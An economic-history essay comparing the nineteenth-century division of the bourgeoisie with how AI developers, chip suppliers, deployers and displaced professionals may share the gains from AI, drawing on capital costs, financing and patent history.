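# The nineteenth-century split of the bourgeoisie as a precedent for how the gains from AI are shared

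## Who the haute and petite bourgeoisie were, and who their AI counterparts might be

The bourgeoisie was the propertied middle class of European towns. Its members ranked below the nobility and above workers and peasants, and lived from trade, finance, manufacturing or the professions. During the nineteenth century, as industry spread across the continent, the class split. Bankers and large industrialists formed the upper part, the *haute bourgeoisie*. Shopkeepers, master artisans and small traders formed the lower part, the *petite bourgeoisie*. Many writers also include clerks and other salaried office workers in this lower part.

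A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, a very large number of firms use them, and some educated employees lose work to them. These groups can be compared with the haute and petite bourgeoisie of the nineteenth century. The split in the bourgeoisie may indicate who will keep the gains from AI if the forces that caused it are at work again, but the comparison is only a metaphor if those forces were specific to the nineteenth century. In either case, it is harder than it seems to decide which groups today correspond to which part of the bourgeoisie.

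### Five people and the line between them

Jacques Laffitte, a liberal banker, helped bring Louis Philippe to the French throne in the revolution of July 1830. According to Marx (1850), in *The Class Struggles in France, 1848 to 1850*, Laffitte remarked while leading the future king to the Paris town hall that the bankers would rule from now on. Marx was a hostile witness. In his account, the bankers ruled together with stock-exchange speculators, railway magnates and the owners of coal and iron mines, while manufacturers were in opposition. Grandin, a manufacturer from Rouen, was the Chamber of Deputies' most violent opponent of Guizot, who led the king's government. Bankers and manufacturers, whom later writers group together as the haute bourgeoisie, were therefore on opposite sides of the Chamber for part of the 1830s and 1840s. France had only about 240,000 voters, and the petite bourgeoisie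 had no political power at all.

Small owners are harder to find by name. Crossick's *Metaphors of the Middle* (1994), a study of the Catholic and conservative writers who took up the cause of small business before the First World War, includes a shopkeeper and a master artisan. The shopkeeper is a baker whom Albert Feyeux, writing in 1887, remembered from childhood. His shop had a plain wooden counter, and its only ornament was a parrot in a wire cage. The artisan is a shoemaker in the Belgian town of Louvain, whose family workshop René Beckers described as harmonious in a 1904 account for a national commission. Both writers admired small enterprise, so the physical details of the baker's shop are probably more reliable than the claim that the workshop was harmonious.

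The baker and the shoemaker earned their living in the same way, which Orlovsky, in *The Petty Bourgeoisie*, describes as living from one's own capital and labour, with help from the family and perhaps a few hired hands. Like Grandin, the shoemaker owned a business, but the shoemaker also did the work.

Clerks owned no part of the business and lived on their pay, as sales clerks did at the Bon Marché, the Paris department store. Crossick reports that critics of such stores complained that clerks worked long hours, had to bow to customers' whims and competed for sales bonuses. Yet clerks valued their weak connection with the middle class. Orlovsky notes that they took pride in wearing business dress to work, and that employers gave them salaries instead of wages, and often separate benefits, to keep them distinct from manual workers.

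The historian Jürgen Kocka (1995), in *The Middle Classes in Europe*, treats doctors, lawyers, professors and senior officials as an educated middle class beside the economic one. When the bourgeoisie divided, they were in the upper part with the merchants and industrialists, while artisans, retailers, innkeepers, minor officials and employees were in the lower. The upper part also included rentiers, who lived mainly on income from property rather than from work or running a business. It made up roughly 5 percent of the population in nineteenth-century Germany. Early in the century, university-trained civil servants there had more power and public esteem than most merchants and manufacturers, but usually less income and wealth.

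### Growth, machines and the revolutions of 1848

The standard explanation for the division is that industrialisation had enlarged the bourgeoisie so much by the middle of the nineteenth century that it separated into layers by business activity and economic function, with bankers and industrialists above tradesmen and white-collar workers. Growth by itself explains little, because the number of bakers can double without any of them rising above the rest. Some other cause is needed to explain why a few did.

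Marx and Engels gave a more definite account in *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848), in which steam and machinery replaced the older manufacturing middle class with "industrial millionaires". Small tradespeople, shopkeepers and handicraftsmen sank towards the working class, partly because they had too little capital to compete with large-scale industry and partly because new methods of production made their skills worthless. Either cause can operate without the other, since a grocer with no rare skill can lose to a bigger shop and a highly skilled weaver can lose to a cheap machine.

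Marx and Engels also wrongly expected small owners to vanish. Orlovsky describes how the petite bourgeoisie survived and reinvented itself several times. Statistics from the start of the twentieth century even showed the number of small workshops rising. Crossick explains that this gave the defenders of small firms little comfort, because they wanted those firms to prosper, not merely exist, and they saw a growing proportion of them as only precarious outworkers for department stores.

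The growth account has a problem with dates at both its start and its end. Wealthy merchants and small masters were already far apart before the factories came. Kocka describes eighteenth-century wholesale merchants, bankers and owners of mines and putting-out systems (networks in which a merchant supplied work to people in their own homes). They usually belonged to the same town communities as the guild masters, but they traded across regions and had much more money, and governments in central and eastern Europe often exempted them from their home towns' rules. In Russia, government-regulated guilds kept prosperous merchants clearly apart from artisans and small tradesmen, and this separation did not depend on industrialization. Hunt, in *The Middle Classes*, finds that long-distance trade already marked out the top of the business class in early modern Europe. Its "merchant princes" sometimes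 bought or married their way into the nobility, and sometimes lost everything. Orlovsky finds that layers were forming even within the guilds before the French Revolution.

A division around 1850 cannot have sorted people into office jobs, because most of those jobs did not yet exist. Orlovsky describes white-collar employees as a product of late nineteenth-century capitalism and its technology, including the typewriter and the cash register. As firms and government offices expanded, they hired many of their clerks from the families of shopkeepers and artisans. Historians therefore often distinguish an old lower middle class, which lived from its own small businesses, from a new one, which grew up beside it and lived from office salaries.

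The petite bourgeoisie did still acquire a separate profile, though by Kocka's dating only in the second half of the century. Until then, he argues, the propertied and educated had kept their ties to the artisans, retailers and minor officials of their towns. They belonged to the same associations, shared a culture of work and family, and opposed both the aristocracy and unrestricted monarchy. The revolutions of 1848 and 1849, in which crowds across much of Europe rejected middle-class leadership, frightened the propertied and educated, and wider voting rights for men and the growth of labour movements frightened them further. They turned from attacking those above them to keeping their distance from those below, just as the legal remains of the old town communities were disappearing.

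This makes the split harder to use as a precedent. Money had long divided the bourgeoisie, and fear of the lower classes did much to turn that division into a social boundary. A new technology could lead to production on the scale of modern industry without leading to revolutions like those of 1848.

### Whether clerks belonged

In strict Marxist usage, the petite bourgeoisie includes only small owners. When Marx and Engels listed the lower strata of the middle class, they named tradespeople, shopkeepers, handicraftsmen and peasants, but not clerks. They predicted that employees ("overlookers, bailiffs and shopmen") would replace the small owners in manufacturing, farming and commerce. The British Marxist Callinicos also limits the term to small owners. He considers them a fairly minor difficulty for a theory with two main classes, and the enormous growth of white-collar employment in the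 twentieth century a much more serious one.

Marxists do not all agree on who belongs to the petty bourgeoisie. In *Classes in Contemporary Capitalism*, Poulantzas distinguished a "traditional" petty bourgeoisie of shopkeepers, artisans and small peasants from a "new" one of clerical workers, supervisors and other salaried staff. Wright, in *Class Boundaries in Advanced Capitalist Societies*, reports that Poulantzas also counted technicians and civil servants in the new group.

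Crossick describes how writers with no interest in Marxism had already had the same argument around 1900. Victor Brants, an economist at Louvain, argued that a middling income and rank did not make clerks middle class, because they lacked the independence that gave small owners their pride and staying power. Paul du Maroussem, who studied the small trades of Paris, wondered whether department-store employees might be a new middle class rising on the ruins of the old. He decided that they were not, because they had neither independence nor anything to hand on to their children. Pierre Moride disagreed. He defined the middle classes as people who enjoyed an average income thanks to their labour *or* their capital, which included office workers, civil servants and the managers of chain stores. Crossick points out that the "or" matters a great deal, because the classic small owner combined the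 two.

Moride admired the new retail chains, and the definition suited him. If the manager of a chain store counts as middle class, then the chain that ruined the grocer changed who belongs to the middle class without destroying it. Anyone who writes about AI faces the same choice of definition. If they count well-paid employees who work with AI as heirs of the small owner, the middle class looks healthy, but it may look small if they count only owners.

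Crossick finds it hard to see small owners as one coherent class, because businesses failed often, only a limited proportion of owners stayed owners throughout their careers, and few passed the shop to the next generation. But Crossick and Haupt note in *Conclusion* that Max Weber, a contemporary, counted the petite bourgeoisie as one of four social classes in the German Empire. It seems safer to use the term for an economic position than for a fixed group of people.

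The broad sense is more useful for a comparison with AI, since many of the people whose work AI threatens are employees. But the comparison still has to distinguish between the old and new lower middle classes, because a shop owner who buys software to do the bookkeeping may gain from the same change that puts a bookkeeper out of work.

### Two ways to match past and present

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains general-purpose models and sells access to them. An AI supplier provides what developers need. For example, Nvidia designs chips, TSMC manufactures them, and cloud companies rent out the computers that contain them. An AI deployer is a firm that uses models in its own products or operations, whether a global bank or a dentist's practice. A displaced professional is an educated worker who loses a job, earns less or never gets hired because AI takes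 over their tasks.

Two economic measures help show who gains. Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use, usually because the resource is scarce or protected. If a company would keep making a chip at a price of $10,000 but can charge $30,000 because nobody else makes one as good, the extra $20,000 is rent. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. The two can change independently. Rent can pass from one firm to another while the labour share stays the same. It is also possible for the labour share to fall without any single firm becoming dominant.

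One way to match the two periods is by rank. Developers, at the top, correspond to the haute bourgeoisie, deployers to the tradesmen, and displaced professionals to the clerks.

The other way is to match the groups by their role in production. Nineteenth-century industrialists mostly used machines that other people had invented. A cotton manufacturer could buy spinning machines from a specialist such as Sharp, Roberts and Company of Manchester, and an engine from Boulton and Watt. On this view, large deployers correspond to the industrialists, developers to the machine makers, and the investors and lenders who pay for data centres to the bankers. Small deployers that have to compete with large ones correspond to the shopkeepers and master artisans.

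| Nineteenth century | Counterpart by rank | Counterpart by function |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers | AI developers | Financiers of computing |
| Industrialists | AI developers | Large AI deployers |
| Machine makers | None | AI developers |
| Shopkeepers and master artisans | AI deployers | Small AI deployers |
| Clerks | Displaced professionals | Uncertain |

Matching by rank is simple, but it comes close to assuming its own conclusion. It puts developers at the top because they look likely to grow rich, which the precedent should help predict. It also puts a global bank in the same row as a dentist. Lawyers and professors were on the upper side of the nineteenth-century line, so matching their successors with the clerks assumes that AI will push them across it. Clerks were also finding work in the new economy, whereas a professional who loses work to AI looks more like the handicraftsman in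 the *Manifesto*, whose skill a new method had made worthless.

Matching by function avoids the circularity but has its own problems. A machine maker who sold a spinning machine outright gave up control of it, whereas a developer that sells access to a model keeps the model, charges for each use and can change the price later, much like a toll road operator. Today's companies can also fit more than one category. Google, for example, trains models, designs chips, rents out computing and uses AI throughout its own products. Suppliers don't fit neatly into either scheme, though the coal and iron owners whom Marx grouped with the bankers are a possible precedent.

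Matching the groups by rank suggests that developers will collect most of the economic rent from AI, while matching them by function suggests that developers will do about as well as machine makers did. In the second case, the larger fortunes could go to the firms that use AI on a large scale or to those who finance the computing. The history of the bourgeoisie isn't enough to determine which expectation is right, because that depends on what is scarce in the AI economy and who controls it.

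## The cost of founding a leading firm

The money to start a business is one thing that can be scarce. A baker needed an oven, a counter and some flour before selling the first loaf, while a railway company had to buy land, build bridges and lay track between cities before it sold a ticket. When starting takes that much money, few people can enter the business, and those who can soon deal mainly with each other. This is the simplest explanation of how a few owners rose above the rest of the bourgeoisie, and AI developers now spend enough to make the comparison tempting.

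### How a fixed cost favours the largest producer

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells. Suppose that keeping a good AI model up to date costs any developer $1 billion a year, and that serving each subscriber costs another $20 a year. A company with 10 million subscribers has to recover $100 of the fixed cost from each of them, so it breaks even at a price of $120. A company with 100 million subscribers has to recover only $10 from each, so it breaks even at $30. If the market price is $50, the large company earns $2 billion a year, while the small one loses $700 million even though its model is just as good.

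Bakers had much less to gain from size. Most of the cost of bread is flour and labour, and every extra loaf needs more of both, so a bakery with twice the customers can charge only slightly less.

The number of firms that can survive also depends on the size of the market. At $50 per subscriber, each company in the example needs about 33 million subscribers to cover its costs, so a market of 100 million can support three companies and a market of a billion can support thirty. But the number of companies may not grow that much. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that where spending more makes a better product, the leading firms spend more as the market grows, which raises the cost of entry.

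### Railways, ironworks and shops

Nineteenth-century businesses differed enormously in what they cost to start. The French sums below are converted at 25 francs to the pound.

| Enterprise | Approximate capital |
|---|---|
| Northern Railway of France, 1845 | £8 million |
| London and Birmingham Railway, opened 1838 | £5.5 million |
| Crédit Mobilier, a Paris investment bank, 1852 | £2.4 million |
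| Le Creusot ironworks, purchase price, 1836 | £107,000 |
| Water-powered cotton mill, 1780s | £3,000 to £5,000 |
| Co-operative shop in Rochdale, 1844 | £28 |

The London and Birmingham Railway cost nearly 200,000 times as much to build as the Rochdale Pioneers' shop cost to open. The shop was an extreme case, since its founders were working people who started with little more than flour, butter, sugar and oatmeal. But very small businesses were normal. When the Paris Chamber of Commerce surveyed the city's industry in 1847 and 1848, it counted 64,816 employers. About half worked alone or with one worker, and only 7,117 had more than ten.

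Cotton, the most famous industry of the industrial revolution, does not fit the theory well because it was fairly cheap to enter. Robert Owen started making spinning machines in Manchester around 1790 with £100 borrowed from his brother, and within ten years he and his partners had agreed to pay £60,000 for the mills at New Lanark. Mill owners could start with family money and grow by reinvesting their profits, whereas a railway had to be largely built before it earned any profits to reinvest.

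Those who did need outside money found that credit went mostly to people who already had money. The Bank of France would buy a trader's bill (a written promise to pay within about three months) only if three people known to be solvent had signed it. A merchant with a friendly banker could easily get the third signature, but a shoemaker had to pay a discount house for it. The banker Seillière, who had employed one of the Schneider brothers, backed them at Le Creusot. Small owners borrowed from suppliers and landlords instead, and were at serious risk of default when trade stopped. In *The Class Struggles in France*, Marx reports that after the revolution of February 1848, overdue bills in Paris came to more than 21 million francs and more than 7,000 of the city's firms had stopped paying rent.

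Company law gradually made it easier to raise money from strangers. Until 1844 an English company normally needed a royal charter or its own Act of Parliament to become a corporation. After that, founders could register one, but its shareholders were still liable for its debts with everything they owned. The Limited Liability Act of 1855 allowed shareholders to risk only what they had put in or promised, and an Act of 1856 let any seven people form such a company by signing a memorandum. In France, a full limited company (*société anonyme*) needed permission from the government, which granted it only about ten times a year between 1807 and 1867. Founders needed no permission if the managers had unlimited liability and only the outside shareholders had limited liability. A law of July 1867 removed the need for permission.

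These reforms came too late to create the haute bourgeoisie. Britain's main railways were running before 1855 because their promoters had obtained individual Acts of Parliament, and the great French lines received their concessions well before 1867. The reforms mattered more to founders who had a sound business but no connections in the ministry.

They also did little to change who had savings to invest. The Northern Railway sold its capital in shares of 500 francs, which was 131 days' pay at the average wage for men in the Paris survey, and the law of 1867 kept 500 francs as the minimum share for all but small companies. Small owners were slow to use the new form. Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, turned his business into a company in 1892, with his wife and five children as the other shareholders. It was not settled that he was free of personal liability for its debts until the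 House of Lords ruled in his favour in 1896.

### Bankers against manufacturers

The people who could finance a railway had different interests from the factory owners who could not. Marx begins his explanation of their conflict before 1848 with the French state's debts. The government kept running deficits, so every few years it had to borrow again on the bankers' terms, and speculators with friends in office profited from knowing in advance how government bond prices would move. Marx puts the state's extraordinary spending in the last years of Louis Philippe at nearly 400 million francs a year. Similarly, the state bore the main costs of the railways while the promoters took the profits. Manufacturers helped pay for all this, and their slogan was "cheap government."

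Marx's account is hostile, but it fits the sums in the table fairly well. The owners on the bankers' side had railways, mines and ironworks, which needed a lot of outside money. Grandin's Rouen, by contrast, was a cotton town. The quarrel did not last. Marx thought the manufacturers went back to the bankers after the revolution because losing part of their profits to finance was better than losing all of them to the workers.

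### The cost of staying at the frontier

AI developers resemble railway companies more than cotton mills. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the largest models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. The study, done for the research group Epoch AI, covered 41 models released up to the end of 2023. It put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $40 million, counting only energy and the part of the hardware's value that the training run used up. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million, twenty times as much, and somebody had to buy it before training could start.

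At that rate, a single training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Growth appears to have been somewhat slower. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have made it about eighteen times as expensive.

The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Before that run, a developer pays to conduct experiments, generate training data and train models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went on the final runs for models it released. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on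 computing rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figures include the cost of serving customers, which rises with sales, so they overstate what a newcomer would need.

Most of the physical equipment belongs to larger companies. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, by the same Epoch AI estimates. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts the capital spending of the five largest American technology firms at $400 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, and a Vanguard chart gives $777 billion for the largest cloud companies. These totals include some spending on ordinary cloud computing.

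### Who guarantees the debt

Epoch AI counts five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Three of them can draw on a parent company's other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to raise outside money.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic financed its computing infrastructure. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in this infrastructure. Investors have since lent or committed to lend nearly that much. The largest deal, for $34.5 billion, pays for Google-designed AI chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, together with Blackstone and several global banks. They lend to a company that exists only to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years.

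Anthropic's record was too short for it to borrow all of this cheaply on its own credit, so the chip company Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the debt. Most of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5 percent, partly because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. In a separate set of loans, worth about $15.2 billion, Google partly protects investors financing data centres that Anthropic will use.

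Broadcom's guarantee serves the same purpose as the third signature on a Paris trader's bill. Anthropic could get one because Broadcom and Google sell more chips when Anthropic expands. A new developer without large orders to offer would have much more trouble getting one. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing at the frontier. That seems right for companies already at the frontier, but we can infer little from it about other companies.

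The cloud companies may not be able to pay for everything out of their own earnings much longer either. Epoch AI calculated from company filings that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70 percent a year and the cash from their operations by about 23 percent. On those trends, their combined spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds.

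This gives lenders a bigger role, but it does not recreate the French conflict. The bankers Marx described could profit from a deficit that hurt manufacturers, whereas Apollo's investors get paid in full only if Anthropic keeps up its lease payments or Broadcom makes up the difference. A conflict is more likely if the payments stop. Broadcom could then take over the lease on the chips or arrange their sale. At one of the data centres, Google could take over the lease on the building, leaving a developer of competing models in control of the site.

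### Whether followers can enter cheaply

The strongest evidence against a lasting capital barrier comes from Anthropic, one of the companies behind it. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, reports that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He adds that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing went into Claude, which is a reason to be careful with the cost trends above.

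Other comparisons support this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models did almost equally well in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. The improvement came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers.

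But a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs between about $120 million and $560 million, based on Denain and Wu's formula for pretraining costs and their assumptions about chip rental and efficiency. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed to catch up. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then used families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe in several sizes, to estimate how much extra computing improves capability. They attributed the improvement that computing could not explain to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given level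 of capability falls about sixfold a year. This figure is rough, because estimates from the three Llama families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Suppose last year's best model cost $100 million to train. If the cost of matching a given model falls sixfold a year, a follower could match it today for about $17 million. If the cost of training the best new model has meanwhile grown 2.4 times, the leader is spending $240 million, about fourteen times as much as the follower. Matching an existing model can therefore become much cheaper while training the best new one becomes more expensive.

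The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number offering the best performance available at some price rose from 2 to 8 over the past three years. Some followers spend far less than the leaders. Denain and Wu report that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on computing for research and development over about a year, each less than a twentieth of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

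Followers can save money if they know from the leaders what works, because they can skip many failed experiments and put more of their budget into final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction. It used about 23 percent of its research computing on final runs, compared with 10 percent at OpenAI, and Anthropic says it collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share was only 12 percent, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

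New methods don't lower costs for a follower who can't learn them, and the leaders guard theirs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Some methods raise the barrier to founding a leading firm because they would not help a small company much even if it knew them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs and become more valuable as runs grow.

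Developers buy much of their knowledge with capital, so knowledge is not really an alternative to it. OpenAI used the nine-tenths of its research computing that did not go into final runs to find out what would work. Kaplan, who gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress, still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But money does not guarantee results. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, point out that Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up with the frontier despite almost unlimited resources.

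Chips are harder to get around, at least for a few years. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate that AI chips took 9 percent of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes in 2025 and would take 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Nvidia and the large cloud companies hold multi-year contracts for that capacity and for memory. A newcomer with $10 billion would probably have to rent chips from an established company, perhaps a competitor.

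The need for capital still keeps most companies away from the frontier, partly because they need it to acquire knowledge and chips. A company content to be a year behind faces a much lower barrier. A frontier model is also less durable than a railway. Trains still run on the London and Birmingham Railway's route, while the OECD finds that a model typically stays at the frontier of price and performance for only a few months. AI developers therefore have to keep spending to stay there, whereas a railway company paid most of its entry cost once.

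## Which firms in a supply chain keep the profit

An AI developer has to earn back what it spends on frontier models, and its customers will pay no more than they have to. Suppliers, makers, users and the users' customers all want a share of the value of a new technology. How much each gets depends mostly on how hard that party is to replace. An inventor whose machine makes cotton yarn much cheaper can stay poor if any good mechanic can copy it.

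### A tool that saves $100

Suppose an AI tool saves an accounting firm $100 of work on each tax return, and the developer pays $10 for the computing. That leaves $90 to share. If only one developer sells such a tool, it can charge $99. The firm still gains a dollar by buying, and the developer keeps $89.

A second developer then offers an equally good tool. If the first charges $99, the second can win the business at $98, and both have a reason to keep cutting until the price is close to $10. The accounting firm now keeps almost all of the $90, although the tool is no more useful than before.

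Other companies in the chain can also change who keeps the profit. If both developers need a chip that only one supplier makes, the supplier can raise the chip's price until the tool costs nearly $100 to run. The accounting firm then pays about as much as it would if one developer had a monopoly, but the developers earn almost nothing. If chips are cheap and every accounting firm buys the tool, the firms undercut each other and their clients end up with the $90.

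In the most realistic case, a leader faces a weaker rival. Suppose the rival's tool also costs $10 to run but saves only $60. If the rival charges $10, the accounting firm is $50 better off, so the leader can charge up to $50 and keep $40 after running costs.

| Who competes | Chip supplier | Developers | Accounting firm | Its clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $0 | $90 | $0 | $0 |
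| Two equal developers | $0 | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| A leader and a weaker rival | $0 | $40 | $50 | $0 |
| Two equal developers, one chip supplier | $90 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Two equal developers, many accounting firms | $0 | $0 | $0 | $90 |

The price war may not last. A price of $10 covers the cost of computing but none of the cost of training the model, so one of the developers may eventually give up, leaving the other free to charge $99.

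The effect of competition among users is also less predictable than the last row suggests. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that when a provider of AI models sells to competing firms, policies that promote price competition among those firms can raise their profits and lower the provider's. It finds that policies promoting competition on quality always lower the firms' profits and raise the provider's, perhaps because better products need more of the provider's services.

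The economist David Teece argued in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that when rivals can easily copy a product, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the other things it needs, such as a factory, a sales force or a repair service. An inventor who owns these can therefore profit even if rivals copy the invention.

### Boulton and Watt's share of the coal

James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had a legal monopoly on a much more efficient steam engine, which Watt had patented in 1769. In 1775 Parliament extended his rights until 1800. The partners normally charged mine owners a third of the money the engine saved on fuel compared with an older one. The owners paid for most of the parts and the building work.

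Cornwall's tin and copper mines had the most to save. According to Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design*, they needed engines to pump out water, and their coal was expensive because it came by sea from Wales. From 1772 the engineer John Smeaton improved the older type of engine until it raised about 9.45 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal. Watt's engine raised 21.6 million in 1776. A mine that burned 100 bushels in one of Smeaton's engines would need only about 44 in one of Watt's. Of the 56 bushels saved, the mine would owe Boulton and Watt the value of about 19 and keep 37.

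Even with a patent, the partners left most of the saving to their customers. A mine owner had to pay for a new engine before saving any coal, and could always keep the old one. Many owners near the coalfields, where fuel was cheap, kept their old engines.

When the patent expired, Boulton and Watt could no longer charge for the coal an engine saved, and their firm became one engine manufacturer among several. Cornish mine owners then made it hard for anyone else to repeat the arrangement. In 1811 they began to sponsor a monthly report on the design and performance of the county's pumping engines, so that every engineer could see what worked best. Arthur Woolf returned to Cornwall around 1812 with a patented engine and asked for a share of the fuel savings, as Boulton and Watt had. Most mine owners waited until his patent expired in 1818.

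Cornish engineers mostly stopped patenting. Nuvolari finds that, counting Woolf's patents, Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from about 9 percent before 1813 to less than 1 percent between 1813 and 1852, when its engineers developed the Cornish pumping engine. According to Scientific American's *“Waste” and “Economy” of Fuel* (1869), the average improved Cornish engine did almost four times as much work as a modernised Watt engine with the same amount of coal. The mines got most of this improvement without paying royalties.

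### Textile inventors and mill owners

Most of the famous textile inventors got much less than Watt. Clark (2002), in *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution*, reports that James Hargreaves, Samuel Crompton and Edmund Cartwright gained nothing from patents on their spinning and weaving machines. John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle for weaving, ruined himself by defending his patent in court. Historians know the verdicts in 18 patent infringement cases from the second half of the eighteenth century, and patent owners won only 7 of them.

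Richard Arkwright is the main exception, but he was also a mill owner. Courts overturned his spinning patents in 1781 and 1785, yet Linda Hall Library's *Richard Arkwright* puts his wealth at more than £500,000 when he died in 1792. Clark attributes most of this money to his factories. The *Gentleman's Magazine*, quoted in Derwent Valley Mills' *Key Figures*, said they brought in more than most German principalities did. Teece's theory would roughly predict this, since Arkwright lost his exclusive rights to the machine but still owned the mills.

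Owning a mill did not guarantee a fortune either. The cotton spinners Samuel Greg and partners earned an average of 11.7 percent a year on their capital between 1796 and 1819, when a safe investment paid about 5 percent. Clark considers this a normal return for a risky business. Richard Hornby and partners earned 11.4 percent in hand-loom weaving, which new machines had not yet transformed. Competition between mills lowered the price of yarn, so the benefit of the spinning inventions went to its buyers. If the inventions had enriched the average firm that used them, Greg should have done much better than Hornby.

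Much of the progress also came from improvements that no single inventor could easily own. *After the great inventions* (2021) finds that the original change from hand to machine spinning brought smaller gains than the later years, when spinning machines became bigger and faster and needed fewer workers.

Still, inventors as a group were far from poor. Bottomley (2019), in *The returns to invention during the British industrial revolution*, examined the estates of 422 inventors who died between 1800 and 1870. About 14 percent of them left at least £50,000, compared with 0.16 percent of all men who died in 1858. To allow for family advantages, Bottomley compared 143 of the inventors with their 253 brothers. Half the brothers left less than £200, but only about one in six of the inventors did.

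Bottomley concludes that invention was profitable. But some inventors, such as Arkwright, also ran businesses, and Bottomley doubts that anyone could neatly separate their business income from their income from inventing. The list also omits forgotten inventors. The evidence shows that inventors did not usually die poor, but it can't show how much of the value of their inventions they kept.

Machine makers had mixed fortunes too. Richard Roberts, the engineer behind Sharp, Roberts and Company, died poor in 1864. Platt Brothers of Oldham became the world's largest maker of textile machinery and employed about 7,000 people by the early 1870s. Its advantage was building good machines in large numbers, which is harder to copy than a design.

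In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators across the US economy kept about 2.2 percent of the gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001. By his estimate, they captured about 7 percent of the gains when an innovation was new, and their extra profits then shrank by about 20 percent a year as competitors caught up.

Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year indefinitely. The innovator gets $7 of this in the first year and 20 percent less each year after that. Discounted at 9 percent a year, the innovator's profits are worth about $26 today and the savings about $1,211, so the innovator's share is 2.2 percent.

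Nordhaus inferred this average from economic statistics, without following individual inventions, and some innovators kept a much larger share. A small share can also be a lot of money. If AI created gains worth $10 trillion, 2.2 percent would be $220 billion.

### Developers between chip makers and customers

In May 2026 Garicano and Saa-Requejo argued that most of the profit from AI will go to companies other than the developers. A business that buys access to a model sends text and gets text back, so it can switch developers by changing a setting. Facebook's users can't leave as easily, because their friends are there. Developers also compete with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

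Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that if the leading developers tried to raise prices significantly, many customers could move to cheaper, less capable models. They note that MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model, costs $1.15 per million output tokens (the fragments of words that a model produces), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 costs $25.

The same prices can support the opposite conclusion. Customers were paying almost 22 times as much for Opus when MiniMax was available, so they can't have regarded the two as close substitutes. If a programming task takes 200,000 output tokens, it costs $5 with Opus and 23 cents with MiniMax. For a company whose programmers cost $60 an hour, Opus is worth the extra $4.77 if it saves them five minutes of corrections. Open-weight models limit what developers can charge, but even a small advantage in quality may justify a large difference in price.

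Developers have much less choice when they buy chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the rents to go to Nvidia, to TSMC and to the three main makers of memory chips, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. But Nvidia and TSMC charge far less than the most eager buyers would pay, and ration their output instead. Garicano and Saa-Requejo explain this as an investment in a larger market later. A cloud company or developer with a long contract at those prices therefore keeps some of the rent that its supplier could have taken.

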